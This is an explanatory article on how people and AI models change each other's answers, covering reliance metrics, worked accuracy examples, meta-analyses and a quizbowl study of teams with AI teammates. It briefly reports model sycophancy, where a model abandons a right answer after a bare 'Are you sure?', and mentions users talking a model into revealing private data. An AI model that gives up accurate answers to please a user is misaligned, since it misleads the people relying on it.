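# Persuasion between people and AI models answering questions together: when accepting advice helps and when it harms

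## What happens when people and AI models answer questions together

When a person and an AI model work on the same question, either can change the other's answer. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learns from very large amounts of text and replies in ordinary sentences. The change can correct a mistake or introduce one. Psychologists and computer scientists have tried to measure when each happens.

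*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from a trivia tournament in which teams of people played alongside AI teammates. One question asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The human players conferred and said nitrogen, then saw the answers from their two AI teammates. One, nicknamed RodeRunner, had answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other, Magicarp, had answered nitrogen with 87% confidence. Both gave explanations. The players hadn't been told whether their own guess was right, and they now had to settle on one answer for the points, which could be nitrogen, carbon or something new.

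They kept nitrogen and scored ten points. Boron has atomic number 5 and fluorine 9, so the midpoint is 7, which is nitrogen. RodeRunner's explanation used the right method but had an arithmetic mistake, and the wrong answer came with the higher of the two confidence figures, 93%. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 93 times in 100 when it gives 93%, so checking its calibration takes a long record of answers, not one miss.

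The exchange had three steps, as in most studies of the subject. A listener gives an initial answer before seeing any advice. A persuader then puts forward an answer, usually with reasons. Finally, the listener gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. Without the initial answer, nobody can tell whether a wrong final answer came from the advice or was what the listener already believed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people use AI advice, and 20 of them recorded answers both before and after the advice. The procedure is a little artificial, because many people ask a chatbot before they have formed any view and so have no initial answer to compare with.

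### The four outcomes

Suppose the listener and the persuader disagree and one of them is right. The exchange can then end in four ways.

| Initial answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right answer kept | Resistance to harmful persuasion |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right answer lost | Harmful persuasion, or over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Wrong answer kept | Under-reliance |
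| Wrong | Right | Right | Wrong answer corrected | Beneficial persuasion |

If the team had given in to RodeRunner and said carbon, it would have lost a right answer. A team that first said oxygen and then took Magicarp's advice would have corrected a wrong one. Over-reliance and harmful persuasion are the same event, described from the listener's side and the persuader's side, respectively. Some papers call beneficial persuasion "positive" or "corrective" and harmful persuasion "negative" or "misleading".

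Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, turned these outcomes into two rates. The first is how often the listener corrected their answer when they began wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often they kept their answer when they began right and the advice was wrong. An ideal listener scores 1 on both. Someone who accepts all advice scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and someone who never changes their answer scores the reverse, so a listener can score 1 on either rate without thinking about the question. A good listener needs discernment, the ability to accept right advice more often than wrong advice, regardless of how much advice they accept overall.

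Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations, and the table shows four of them. In the other four, the initial answer and the advice are both right or both wrong. Schemmer and colleagues studied questions with two options, where this means that the adviser merely confirmed what the listener already thought, and they left such cases out. If all three answers are the same, we can't tell whether the listener relied on the adviser or on their own judgment. If the listener and adviser agree but the final answer is different, the listener has followed neither. When a question has more than two options, the listener and adviser can also give different wrong answers. For example, if a team wrongly says oxygen and its AI teammate wrongly says carbon, switching to carbon doesn't change the team's score.

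Researchers define over-reliance differently. Under the oldest of the three schemes that Raees and Papangelis compare, a listener who starts with a wrong answer, hears the same wrong answer from the AI and sticks with it has over-relied, even though the advice changed nothing. Another scheme uses "beneficial over-reliance" for what the table above lists as a corrected answer. Over-reliance rates from different papers may therefore not be comparable. The narrower definition seems better for studying persuasion because it counts only cases in which the advice could have made a difference. Schemmer and colleagues add that it matters ethically whether an adviser talked someone into a mistake or the person would have made it alone.

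The outcomes also cover only the answers, not the reasoning behind them. A listener can reach the right answer through a bad argument, and RodeRunner's explanation was mostly sound but ended in a wrong answer.

### Measuring how far advice moves an answer

Psychologists used the three steps long before chatbots existed. Sniezek and Buckley (1995) named this design the judge-advisor system in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The "judge" is the listener, who must make the final decision, and the "advisor" gives the judge an opinion.

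Studies in this tradition mostly use questions with numerical answers. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, had students estimate the dates of fifteen historical events. The students then saw each question again, along with their own estimate and another student's, and gave a final date. They earned a small bonus for accuracy, which gave them a reason to use the advice well. In his sample question, the student has estimated that the Suez Canal first opened in 1905, and "advisor K" has estimated 1830.

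With numbers the listener can move part of the way, and the standard measure records how far:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose the student settles on 1875, moving 30 years out of a possible 75. The weight of advice is then 0.4. It would be 0 if the student ignored the advice and 1 if they adopted it outright. As Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) note, the formula treats the final answer as a weighted average of the first answer and the advice. Here the weights are 60% on 1905 and 40% on 1830.

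The canal opened in 1869, so the student's first guess was 36 years too late and the advice was 39 years too early, but the compromise was off by only six years. When the answer is a number, people can gain from advice that is worse than their own guess, provided one is too high and the other too low. Such a compromise isn't possible when a team must choose between distinct answers, such as carbon and nitrogen.

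The weight is undefined when the advice equals the initial answer, because the denominator is zero. If the two are nearly equal, a tiny adjustment can produce an enormous weight, so researchers cap it, usually at 1. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, set the cap at 5 instead. Their participants answered two-option questions on a sliding scale from "definitely" one answer to "definitely" the other, and the higher cap left room for people who ended up surer than their adviser. A negative weight means that the listener moved away from the advice. The weight doesn't measure whether the advice was accurate, so 0.4 could describe a move toward a terrible estimate or a perfect one.

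When answers come from a fixed set, there is no distance between them to measure, so researchers count how often people change their answer. The usual measure is the switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people drop their initial answer and adopt the advice. People who already agree with the advice have nothing to switch to. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) accounts for this by defining reliance as the probability that the decision-maker chooses the AI's answer given that the person's answer and the AI's differ.

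Like the weight of advice, the switch fraction doesn't measure whether the accepted advice was right. Two listeners who each switch in 10 out of 20 disagreements have the same switch fraction, even if one accepted ten right suggestions and the other accepted ten wrong ones. Telling them apart requires a record of who was right, so the discussion below relies mainly on the four outcomes.

### Who persuades whom

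In the nitrogen case the persuaders were models and the listeners were people, but the roles can be reversed. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a simple test from earlier research. A model answers a trivia question, receives the reply "I don't think so. Are you sure?" and is then asked for its final answer. A change of answer after this challenge is called a flip. The challenge contains no evidence about the question, so it gives the model very little reason to abandon a right answer. When a model does so anyway, one possible cause is sycophancy, its tendency to agree with the person it is talking to at the expense of accuracy.

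Models can persuade each other as well. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues put two models into a discussion of up to four turns that ends early if they agree. Each model first answers alone, so that both have an answer to defend or give up, and then they alternate between persuading and listening. A person and a chatbot also switch roles in ordinary conversation, such as when the user disputes an answer and the chatbot replies with a counter-argument.

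Developers can train a model to be better or worse at judging when to accept advice. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same conversation to make the model more likely to give the preferred one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is one way to do this. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues propose persuasion-balanced training, which applies preference training to equal numbers of cases in which the model should change its answer and cases in which it should keep it.

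### Persuasion and deference

The fact that a team switched its answer doesn't show why it switched. The team might take carbon because the explanation convinced them, or because 93 is more than 87. In persuasion in the strict sense, the persuader offers something about the question that the listener can examine, and the listener comes to see the question differently. Someone who defers judges the source and takes whatever answer it gives, without needing a view of the question.

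Much research on advice is about deference rather than persuasion. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) count any information from another person, or even from an algorithm, as advice, whether or not anyone argues for it. Yaniv's student learns that advisor K said 1830, but not why. Experiments on models can also leave out the reasons. In a prompt from *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), the model is told which of two answers another model chose and the percentage chance that this other model is correct, but is given no argument for the choice. It may then change the initial answer.

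Yaniv draws a related contrast between persuaders, who want to move the other party in a particular direction, and advice seekers, who mainly want a better decision. These aims can coincide, as when an AI teammate argues for an answer and the team wants to win, but they diverge when, say, a financial adviser earns a commission on the product.

Experimenters can partly separate deference from persuasion by holding the answer fixed and varying the reasons. Schemmer and colleagues asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. Any difference between the groups must come from the highlighting, but it doesn't necessarily show persuasion, because people may defer to the AI after taking an explanation as a general sign of competence without checking it. People can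 also rely on a source without trusting it, since trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior. For example, a customer may take a bank adviser's suggestion without much trust in the adviser because it still looks like the best choice available.

### Why researchers use quiz questions

Counting how often advice helps or harms requires knowing the right answer. With quiz questions, the experimenter knows it and can mark the initial answer, the advice and the final answer as right or wrong.

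Many of the questions that people bring to a chatbot may have no single correct answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), for example, concerns personal and moral advice. An experimenter can count how often people change their minds about whether to forgive a friend, but has no answer key for sorting those changes into beneficial and harmful. Persuasion can also cause harm that doesn't depend on whether an answer is correct. When a user talks a model into revealing private data, the harm is that the model answered at all, so researchers need a rule about what the model should refuse before they can count how often this happens.

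Gor and colleagues caution that competitive trivia may not resemble medical diagnosis or legal review, where people decide under different pressures. Their sessions also lasted only about two hours, too short to show how trust develops over months. Their players knew the game well and wanted to win, whereas in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, often crowd workers doing a task that had little to do with their expertise.

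Experimenters also choose how often the advice is wrong. The AI adviser in the hotel-review study classified 86% of reviews correctly, but Schemmer and colleagues picked reviews so that exactly half of its advice was wrong, because otherwise they would have had little bad advice to study. A participant who accepted all the advice would have scored 50% on those reviews, compared with 86% if the adviser had performed at its usual accuracy.

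## When changing an answer on advice raises accuracy

Advice raises a listener's accuracy when it corrects more answers than it spoils. To work out the result, start with the listener's own right answers, add the wrong answers that the adviser corrects, and subtract the right answers that the listener gives up. As a share of all questions, this comes to:

final accuracy = h + (1 − h)·a·u − h·b·v

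Here h is the listener's accuracy before any advice. The adviser is right on a share a of the questions that the listener gets wrong, and wrong on a share b of the questions that the listener gets right. The listener accepts the advice at rate u when the listener is wrong and the adviser is right, and at rate v when the listener is right and the adviser is wrong. Beneficial persuasion therefore happens on a share (1 − h)·a·u of all questions, and harmful persuasion on a share h·b·v. The two rates that Schemmer and colleagues defined are u and 1 − v.

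The formula holds however the listener decides, as long as the final answer is one of the two already given. It doesn't cover discussions that produce a right answer neither side started with. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler version, which also assumes that the person and the AI make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, the AI is as accurate on the questions the person gets wrong as on those the person gets right.

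### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A person answers 1,000 questions and gets 430 right. The AI is right on 380 of the 570 questions the person gets wrong, and wrong on 130 of the 430 the person gets right, so it would score 680 on its own. A weak adviser is right on 200 of the 570 and wrong on 230 of the 430, so it would score 400 on its own.

| Listener | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Score with the good adviser | Score with the weak adviser |
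|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0% | 0% | 430 | 430 |
| Always defers | 100% | 100% | 680 | 400 |
| Selective | 80% | 30% | 695 | 521 |
| Facing a more persuasive AI | 95% | 70% | 700 | 459 |
| Perfect discernment | 100% | 0% | 810 | 630 |

With the good adviser, the selective listener corrects 304 wrong answers and loses 39 right ones, for a score of 695. If the developer makes the AI more persuasive, so that the person accepts 95% of its right advice and 70% of its wrong advice, the person corrects 57 more answers but also loses 52 more, and the score rises by only five.

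With the weak adviser, the same increase in persuasiveness lowers the score from 521 to 459, because the listener corrects 30 more wrong answers but gives up 92 more right ones. Persuasiveness without discernment therefore lowers the score with a bad adviser much more than it raises it with a good one. A developer who tested the more persuasive AI only on questions that it usually gets right would see the score rise from 695 to 700 and might take this for an improvement.

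The selective listener also gains from the weak adviser, even though that adviser is less accurate than the listener. Advice raises accuracy whenever (1 − h)·a·u is larger than h·b·v, and a listener who rejects most wrong advice can meet that condition with a poor adviser.

Outscoring the good adviser is harder for a listener than improving on their own unaided score. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that someone with a more accurate AI can do better than they would alone by following it every time, which raises the question of why the person is involved at all. To outscore the AI too, the listener must reject wrong advice on more questions than they reject right advice. The selective listener rejects wrong advice on 91 questions and right advice on 76, and so gets only 15 more questions right than the AI.

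### When to switch

A listener who disagrees with an adviser should switch when the adviser's answer is more likely to be right than their own, given the disagreement and the reasons offered. If a third answer looks more likely than either, they should give that one.

In the example, the good adviser is right and the person wrong on 380 questions, and the reverse is true on 130. Before the person hears any reasons, the odds therefore favor switching by 380 to 130, or about 2.9 to 1. With the weak adviser, the odds of 200 to 230 slightly favor keeping the original answer.

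The listener can then use the adviser's reasons to update the odds. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the listener multiplies the odds by how many times more often such reasons accompany right advice than wrong advice. If the weak adviser quotes a reference book three times as often when it is right as when it is wrong, a quotation turns odds of 200 to 230 into 600 to 230, and the listener should switch. If the adviser can write an equally fluent explanation for any answer, fluency multiplies the odds by one and should not affect the decision.

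Whether switching helps also depends on the listener's own confidence. The odds of 380 to 130 are an average over easy and hard questions. Listeners are presumably right more often when they feel certain, so keeping their answer may then be the better choice, even when the good adviser disagrees.

Hearing advice would not, on average, make someone who applied this rule perfectly less accurate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives this for an ideal decision-maker and concludes that when access to an AI makes people less accurate, the cause must be how they use it. Its model also implies that advice adds less when the person is more expert or when the AI's information overlaps with what the person already has. However, applying the rule requires knowing the odds, and the typical chatbot user has no record of how their past disagreements with the chatbot turned out.

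### Why an adviser's overall accuracy misleads

The switching rule uses the adviser's accuracy in disagreements, which can be very different from its overall accuracy. Berger and colleagues examined ten datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The AI was right 77% of the time overall, but only about 62% of the time when it disagreed with the person. Disagreements made up about a third of cases (the AI was right in 21% of all cases and wrong in 13%). Most of the AI's right answers matched the answer the person already had, so the person couldn't gain from hearing them.

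Even a 62% chance that the advice was right would have justified switching in a typical disagreement, if the person had nothing else to go on. People adopted right advice 34% of the time and rejected wrong advice 80% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, they corrected about 71 wrong answers and gave up about 26 right ones, a net gain of 45 right answers. Always following the advice would have gained about 80.

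Two AIs with the same overall accuracy can also help the same person by different amounts. Suppose the person who gets 430 right replaces the good adviser with another AI that also scores 680 but shares more of the person's mistakes. This AI correctly answers 280 of the 570 questions the person gets wrong, and misses 30 of the 430 the person gets right. The selective listener now finishes with 645 instead of 695, and perfect discernment would yield 710 instead of 810.

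An AI that scored 650, but was right on 370 of the 570, would bring the selective listener's score to 681. A less accurate adviser can therefore be more useful. Alex Moehring, who studies how radiologists use AI, makes this point in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, and adds that radiologists tend to overlook how much of their information the AI also has.

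Shared errors also make agreement less informative. Suppose a person answers 700 of 1,000 two-option questions correctly and an AI answers 800 correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 560 questions and both are wrong on 60, so an answer they agree on is right 90% of the time. But if the person also gets wrong all 200 questions that the AI gets wrong, they agree on 900 answers, of which 700, or 78%, are right. That is slightly below the AI's own 80%, so the person's agreement gives no reason to trust the answer more. Something like this could happen if the person had read the same mistaken web pages that the model learned from.

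### Discernment and willingness to switch

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, measures a listener's discernment separately from their willingness to switch. In this model, each piece of advice strikes the listener as more or less convincing, and the listener accepts any advice above some threshold. Right advice is more convincing on average than wrong advice, but the two overlap. Discernment is the distance between their averages, and a lower threshold means the listener is more willing to switch.

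Berger and colleagues calculate both from the acceptance rates:

d′ = z(u) − z(v)

c = −½·[z(u) + z(v)]

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. Discernment, d′, is zero for a listener who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The threshold, c, is negative for people who switch readily and positive for people who tend to keep their answers.

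In the invented example, the selective listener has a d′ of 1.37 and a c of −0.16. With the more persuasive AI, d′ falls to 1.12 and c to −1.08. The extra persuasiveness mainly lowers the threshold, but it also makes discernment slightly worse.

Berger and colleagues show that the best threshold for accepting advice is neutral when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, lower when the AI is better, and higher when the person is better. By changing only their threshold, the selective listener could reach at most 713 with the good adviser, accepting about 93% of its right advice and 54% of its wrong advice. With the weak adviser, they could reach at most 524, accepting 72% of its right advice and 22% of its wrong advice. Perfect discernment would give 810 with the good adviser, almost a hundred more than any change of threshold can achieve.

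Real listeners can have a poorly placed threshold, poor discernment, or both. In one of the ten datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They were right 51% of the time, while the AI was right 87% of the time. According to Berger and colleagues, those people could have done much better just by accepting more advice. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative. They were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and their threshold was already close to neutral, so they would have needed more discernment to improve much. Averaged over all ten datasets, people accepted right advice 34% of the time and wrong advice 20% of the time. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means that people could hardly tell right advice from wrong and were reluctant to switch.

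### Combining judgments without persuasion

A person and an AI can also answer separately and let a statistical formula combine their answers. Neither has to persuade the other, so the result shows how much useful information their judgments contain together.

In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, oven and bicycle, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs sorted the same photographs. The researchers then built a statistical model that combined the answers of two people, two programs, or a person and a program. They used some of the images to estimate how much weight the model should give each answer at each level of confidence, and tested it on the rest.

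People and programs often failed on different pictures. Some images that at most one of six people recognized were easy for the programs, and some that all six people recognized with high confidence were misidentified by nearly every program. After accounting for the right answer, the estimated correlation between the confidence of two members of a pair was about 0.4 for a person and a program, about 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two programs.

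A person and a program could outperform both two people and two programs because their errors overlapped less. This sometimes happened even when the program was less accurate than the person, so adding a mediocre program could help more than a second person would. But Steyvers and colleagues describe the range of accuracy differences that worked as relatively narrow, and calculate that it would have limits even if the person's and the program's errors were completely uncorrelated.

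Confidence ratings made the mixed pairs considerably more accurate. On the most distorted images, the pairs reached 63.6% when the model used only their answers, 68.6% when it also used the person's confidence, and 70.7% when it used the program's confidence instead. Accuracy rose to 74.8% when the model used both ratings and corrected for the mistakes that the person and the program each tended to make on particular categories. Confidence helps here, as in the switching rule, because it shows which of the two is more likely to be right about a particular image.

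These results don't show that a person would do as well after hearing the program's answer. The statistical model learned how reliable everyone was from a set of images with known answers, which a person deciding whether to switch usually doesn't have. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the theoretical part of the analysis also takes these quantities as known, and argues that uncertainty about them could be one reason such gains are hard to get in practice. Steyvers and colleagues also used an unusual benchmark. They compared mixed pairs with other pairs, but someone deciding whether to use an AI at all would want to know whether the team beats its better member.

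### How often teams beat their better member

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, looked for every experiment published between January 2020 and June 2023 that tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input.

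The meta-analysis combined scores from very different tasks using Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, using only the better of the two would have been more accurate.

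Teams beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 when it was better. They lost 0.27 on tasks that required a choice between fixed options, like the quiz questions and diagnoses discussed here, and gained 0.19 on tasks such as writing or making images. The gain rests on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

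Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. They cite an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was 73% accurate on two tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which was higher than either scored alone.

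Part of this pattern would appear even if people were equally discerning on both tasks. If they accepted half of the right advice and a fifth of the wrong advice each time, and their errors were independent of the AI's, the formula at the start of this section would give 68% on the hotel reviews, below the AI's 73%, and 84% on the birds, above the people's own 81%. The team is being compared with its better member, so every piece of right advice that people reject counts against it when the AI is better, while a few good corrections are enough when the person is better. Still, the people judging birds scored 90%, not 84%, so they probably were more discerning, as Vaccaro and colleagues suspect.

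The 2024 analysis mostly covers AI systems that came before today's chatbots. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in the 2022 and 2023 studies alone, that analysis found no overall difference between the team and its better member. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI, which produces text or images, and drew on 420 papers, nearly all of them absent from the earlier analysis. People with AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. This makes it less likely that the 2022 and 2023 result meant teams were catching up.

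The figure of 0.35 comes from only 54 experiments, because most of the 420 papers never tested the AI on its own. Excluding eight experiments with unusual results lowers it to 0.20. AI agents also searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

These figures are all averages, so they don't show what share of teams beat their better member. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 studies by Liu and colleagues found that teams in health care did so less often than expected. But the quiz teams that Gor and colleagues studied did beat their better member, finishing with 81.7% of their answers right, compared with 42.8% for their own first guesses and 59.4% for an AI teammate picked at random.

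Experiments may also make it unusually hard for people to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis and found that participants learned the right answer after each case in only 10. Without that feedback, participants have little chance of learning whether the AI is more likely to be right when they disagree with it. When the AI explained its answers but participants got no feedback, teams did worse than their better member by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, though this estimate comes from only 24 comparisons and its margin of error includes zero. No experiment in the 74 papers gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so the difference could have another cause.

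## What expert quiz teams did with AI advice

Gor and colleagues studied quiz players who could watch their AI teammates succeed and fail, which participants in most advice experiments cannot do. Twenty-three experienced players formed nine teams for two QANTA (2025) tournaments in June 2025, one at the University of Maryland and one online. Over 24 games, the researchers recorded 1,440 decisions on whether to adopt an AI's answer and 387 on whether to let an AI answer alone.

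The results below come from the published version of the study. An earlier preprint has slightly different figures, such as 81.7% instead of 81.4% for the teams' final accuracy and 3.9% instead of 3.7% for under-reliance. The preprint also contains some counts that the published version lacks.

### How the tournament worked

The game was quizbowl, an academic trivia contest between two teams. Each game had 20 rounds, and each round opened with a "tossup", a question that starts with obscure clues and gets easier as the moderator reads on. Any player, human or AI, could buzz in with an answer. A right answer earned ten points and a "bonus", a three-part question. A wrong answer could lose the team five points, and it barred the whole team from answering that question again.

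Teams took advice on the bonus. For each part, as in the nitrogen example, the players gave an initial answer, saw their two AIs' answers, and then gave a final answer, which was the only one that counted toward the score.

Teams picked their AI teammates in a draft. The lowest-scoring team chose first, so weaker teams had the first chance at the best AIs. The highest-scoring team chose last but made two picks in a row, and then the order reversed. At the start the players knew the AIs only by nickname, so they had to judge them by watching them play.

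Outside entrants had built the AIs in a four-week open competition. The 16 agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Command-R and similar models, all since superseded. The agents' accuracy on the tournament's questions ranged from 30% to 80%. Some agents used a single model, while others passed the question through as many as four. In one four-model agent, the first model proposed an answer, the second scored it, the third adjusted the confidence and the fourth wrote the explanation, so the explanation players read didn't come from the model that had proposed the answer.

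The organizers wanted people and AIs to miss different questions. Writers used software that let them test drafts against an AI, and QANTA asked for question sets on topics that computers struggle with. Even so, only 11% of the bonus questions were clearly harder for the AIs, while 45% were clearly harder for the people. The rest were about equally hard for both.

### How much the advice helped

| Answer | Right |
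|---|---|
| The team's initial answer | 42.6% |
| One of its two AIs, picked at random | 59.2% |
| The better AI on each question | 77.5% |
| At least one of the three answers | 80.5% |
| The team's final answer | 81.4% |

The teams scored higher than 77.5%, the score from following the better of their AIs on each question. A team would need an answer key to pick the better AI every time, so 77.5% is more than it could have scored by following either AI throughout.

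They also scored slightly higher than they would have by picking a right answer whenever one of the three available was right. Teams kept 98.0% of their right initial answers and adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time when they had begun wrong. Those rates account for a score of about 77.5%, so the remaining four points, or roughly 56 decisions, must have come from right answers that were not among the three. Gor and colleagues report that teams found the right answer in 5.5% of the cases where all three were wrong. That would be only about 15 decisions, so the figures are not quite consistent. Some new answers may have come from the AI's explanations, which could mention the right answer even when the AI's own answer was wrong.

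The same team answered the same question before and after seeing the AIs' answers, so differences between teams or questions can't explain the rise of almost 39 points. However, no team got a second discussion without the AIs' answers, and some might have corrected themselves in one. The initial answer also didn't count toward the score, which gave players less reason to work hard at it. Both make the AIs look more helpful than they were, but they probably account for only a small part of the rise.

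The design provides much weaker evidence about why a team changed its answer. The study did not randomly vary the explanations, the confidence scores or the agreement between AIs, so an AI that gave a good explanation may have had an easier question.

### How teams chose between answers

To find out what players relied on, one researcher watched recordings of the games and noted which evidence players mentioned as they conferred. The table covers answers that teams revised after seeing the AIs' answers.

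| What the team went by | Share of decisions | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| The two AIs agreed | 54.8% | 100% |
| The players' own knowledge | 35.0% | 92.4% |
| An AI's explanation | 4.4% | 85.7% |
| An AI's reputation | 2.0% | 69.2% |
| A confidence score | 2.2% | 52.3% |
| No clear basis | 1.5% | 31.2% |

Few of these decisions involved persuasion in the strict sense, since players cited an explanation in only 4.4% of cases. More than half the time, they deferred to two AIs that agreed. In another third of cases, they used what they already knew, presumably because a player who can't recall a name may still recognize it when an AI supplies it. Trivia suits this kind of checking because players can compare a suggested answer with the clues. Someone asking a chatbot about a medical symptom may have nothing similar to check the answer against.

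The table's exclusions made a score of 100% for AI agreement almost certain, so the score doesn't show that two AIs were always right when they agreed. In the preprint, Gor and colleagues explain that the table leaves out every case in which neither the team nor either AI had the right answer. A team that followed two AIs to a wrong answer would therefore appear only if its own initial answer had been right. The published appendix counts only seven cases in which a team was right and both AIs agreed on a different answer, and the team kept its answer in all seven.

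Overall, when the AIs agreed on an answer, it could have been right anywhere from about 67% to 98% of the time. The appendix implies that they agreed on the right answer in about 600 decisions and on a wrong one in 12. Another 285 or so decisions are missing from the count, apparently because nobody had the right answer, and the AIs could have agreed on a wrong answer in any number of those. QANTA's *2025 Competition Results* records one shared mistake on a question about the painter René Magritte. The answer was "apple", but several AI systems converged on wrong answers such as "skull".

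Confidence scores did little better than chance. One reason is that different people built the agents, which produced their scores in different ways. An AI that reports 93% confidence isn't necessarily more likely to be right than another that reports 87%. According to Gor and colleagues, the scores were more useful for comparing one agent's answers with each other than for comparing agents. The AIs could also be very confident in wrong answers. Some named Liszt or Chopin when given a description of Clara Schumann's music.

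The evidence on confidence scores is limited, though. The preprint's version of the table implies that teams relied on them for about 11 decisions and were right in six. These were probably also hard cases, since a team with better evidence would have used it. A more direct test would be to count how often the right AI had the higher score, across all questions where the two AIs disagreed and one was right.

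In a call for entries before the tournament, Jordan predicted that a model's awareness of its own limits would matter more than its accuracy. Jordan expected a team to do better with a model that was right 66% of the time and otherwise said "I don't know" than with one that was right 75% of the time but convincing when wrong. The tournament did not test this prediction because the agents differed in too many other ways.

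### How often teams turned down right answers

Gor and colleagues conclude that teams under-relied on AI (3.7%) more than they over-relied on it (1.5%). But if teams adopted a correct AI answer 94.4% of the time, they failed to do so 5.6% of the time, which doesn't match the 3.7% reported for under-reliance.

Part of the gap could come from the definition of under-reliance, which here covers only teams that kept their initial answer. It excludes teams that switched from one wrong answer to another, although they also missed the right one.

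The denominator is a bigger problem, because the published version doesn't give one for the 3.7% and the preprint's is too large. The preprint reports 3.9% of 998 cases, but teams began with a wrong answer in only about 827 of the 1,440 decisions, and at least one AI was right in only about 546 of those. A chart in the published appendix has more plausible counts, although it prints its percentages a hundred times too large. In that chart, teams that began with a wrong answer had the right answer available in 514 cases and kept their wrong answer in 36 of them, or 7.0%. The real rate is probably nearer 6% or 7% than 3.7%.

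The over-reliance figure also looks too low. In the same chart, teams that began with the right answer gave it up in 9 of 641 cases, or 1.4%. But in 398 of the 641, both AIs agreed with the team, so the team had no wrong advice to resist. Excluding those 398 cases, the rate is 9 in 243, or 3.7%.

Even at the higher rates, the quiz teams did very well, changing their answer about 93% of the time when they should have and about 4% of the time when they shouldn't have. That gives a d′ of more than 3, compared with about 0.4 in the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues examined.

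The comparison makes the quiz teams look somewhat better than they were, because they often had no firm answer to abandon. In about half of all decisions, they had no initial answer or weren't confident in it, and in those cases they took an AI's answer 96.3% of the time. Confident teams were much harder to correct. In the preprint, they kept a wrong answer in 16.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. Those rates use the same doubtful denominators, but miscounting alone is unlikely to explain a fifteenfold difference.

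Carroll (2026) reports another explanation from the researchers in *Can AI and People Play Nice?*, a feature in the university's magazine. They said teams stuck with wrong answers because the AI had failed to make a logical case for the right ones, not simply out of stubbornness. This fits what players said about explanations, but the study didn't test it directly. Jordan Boyd-Graber, who leads the project, also told Carroll that people believe in themselves less than they should. The counts don't support this for the bonus questions, where teams wrongly kept an answer 36 times and wrongly gave one up nine times.

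### When one AI agrees with a wrong answer

Teams that began with a wrong answer kept it 60.7% of the time when one of their AIs agreed with it and the other had the right answer. Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes.

The effect is large, but the number of cases is small. The rate is 57.6% in the published introduction, 64.5% of 31 cases in the preprint, and 72% of 25 cases in the published appendix's chart. All three are well above the rate for other wrong answers. In the appendix, teams kept a wrong answer in only 2 of 200 cases when both AIs agreed on the right answer, and in 15 of 284 when the team and the two AIs all gave different answers.

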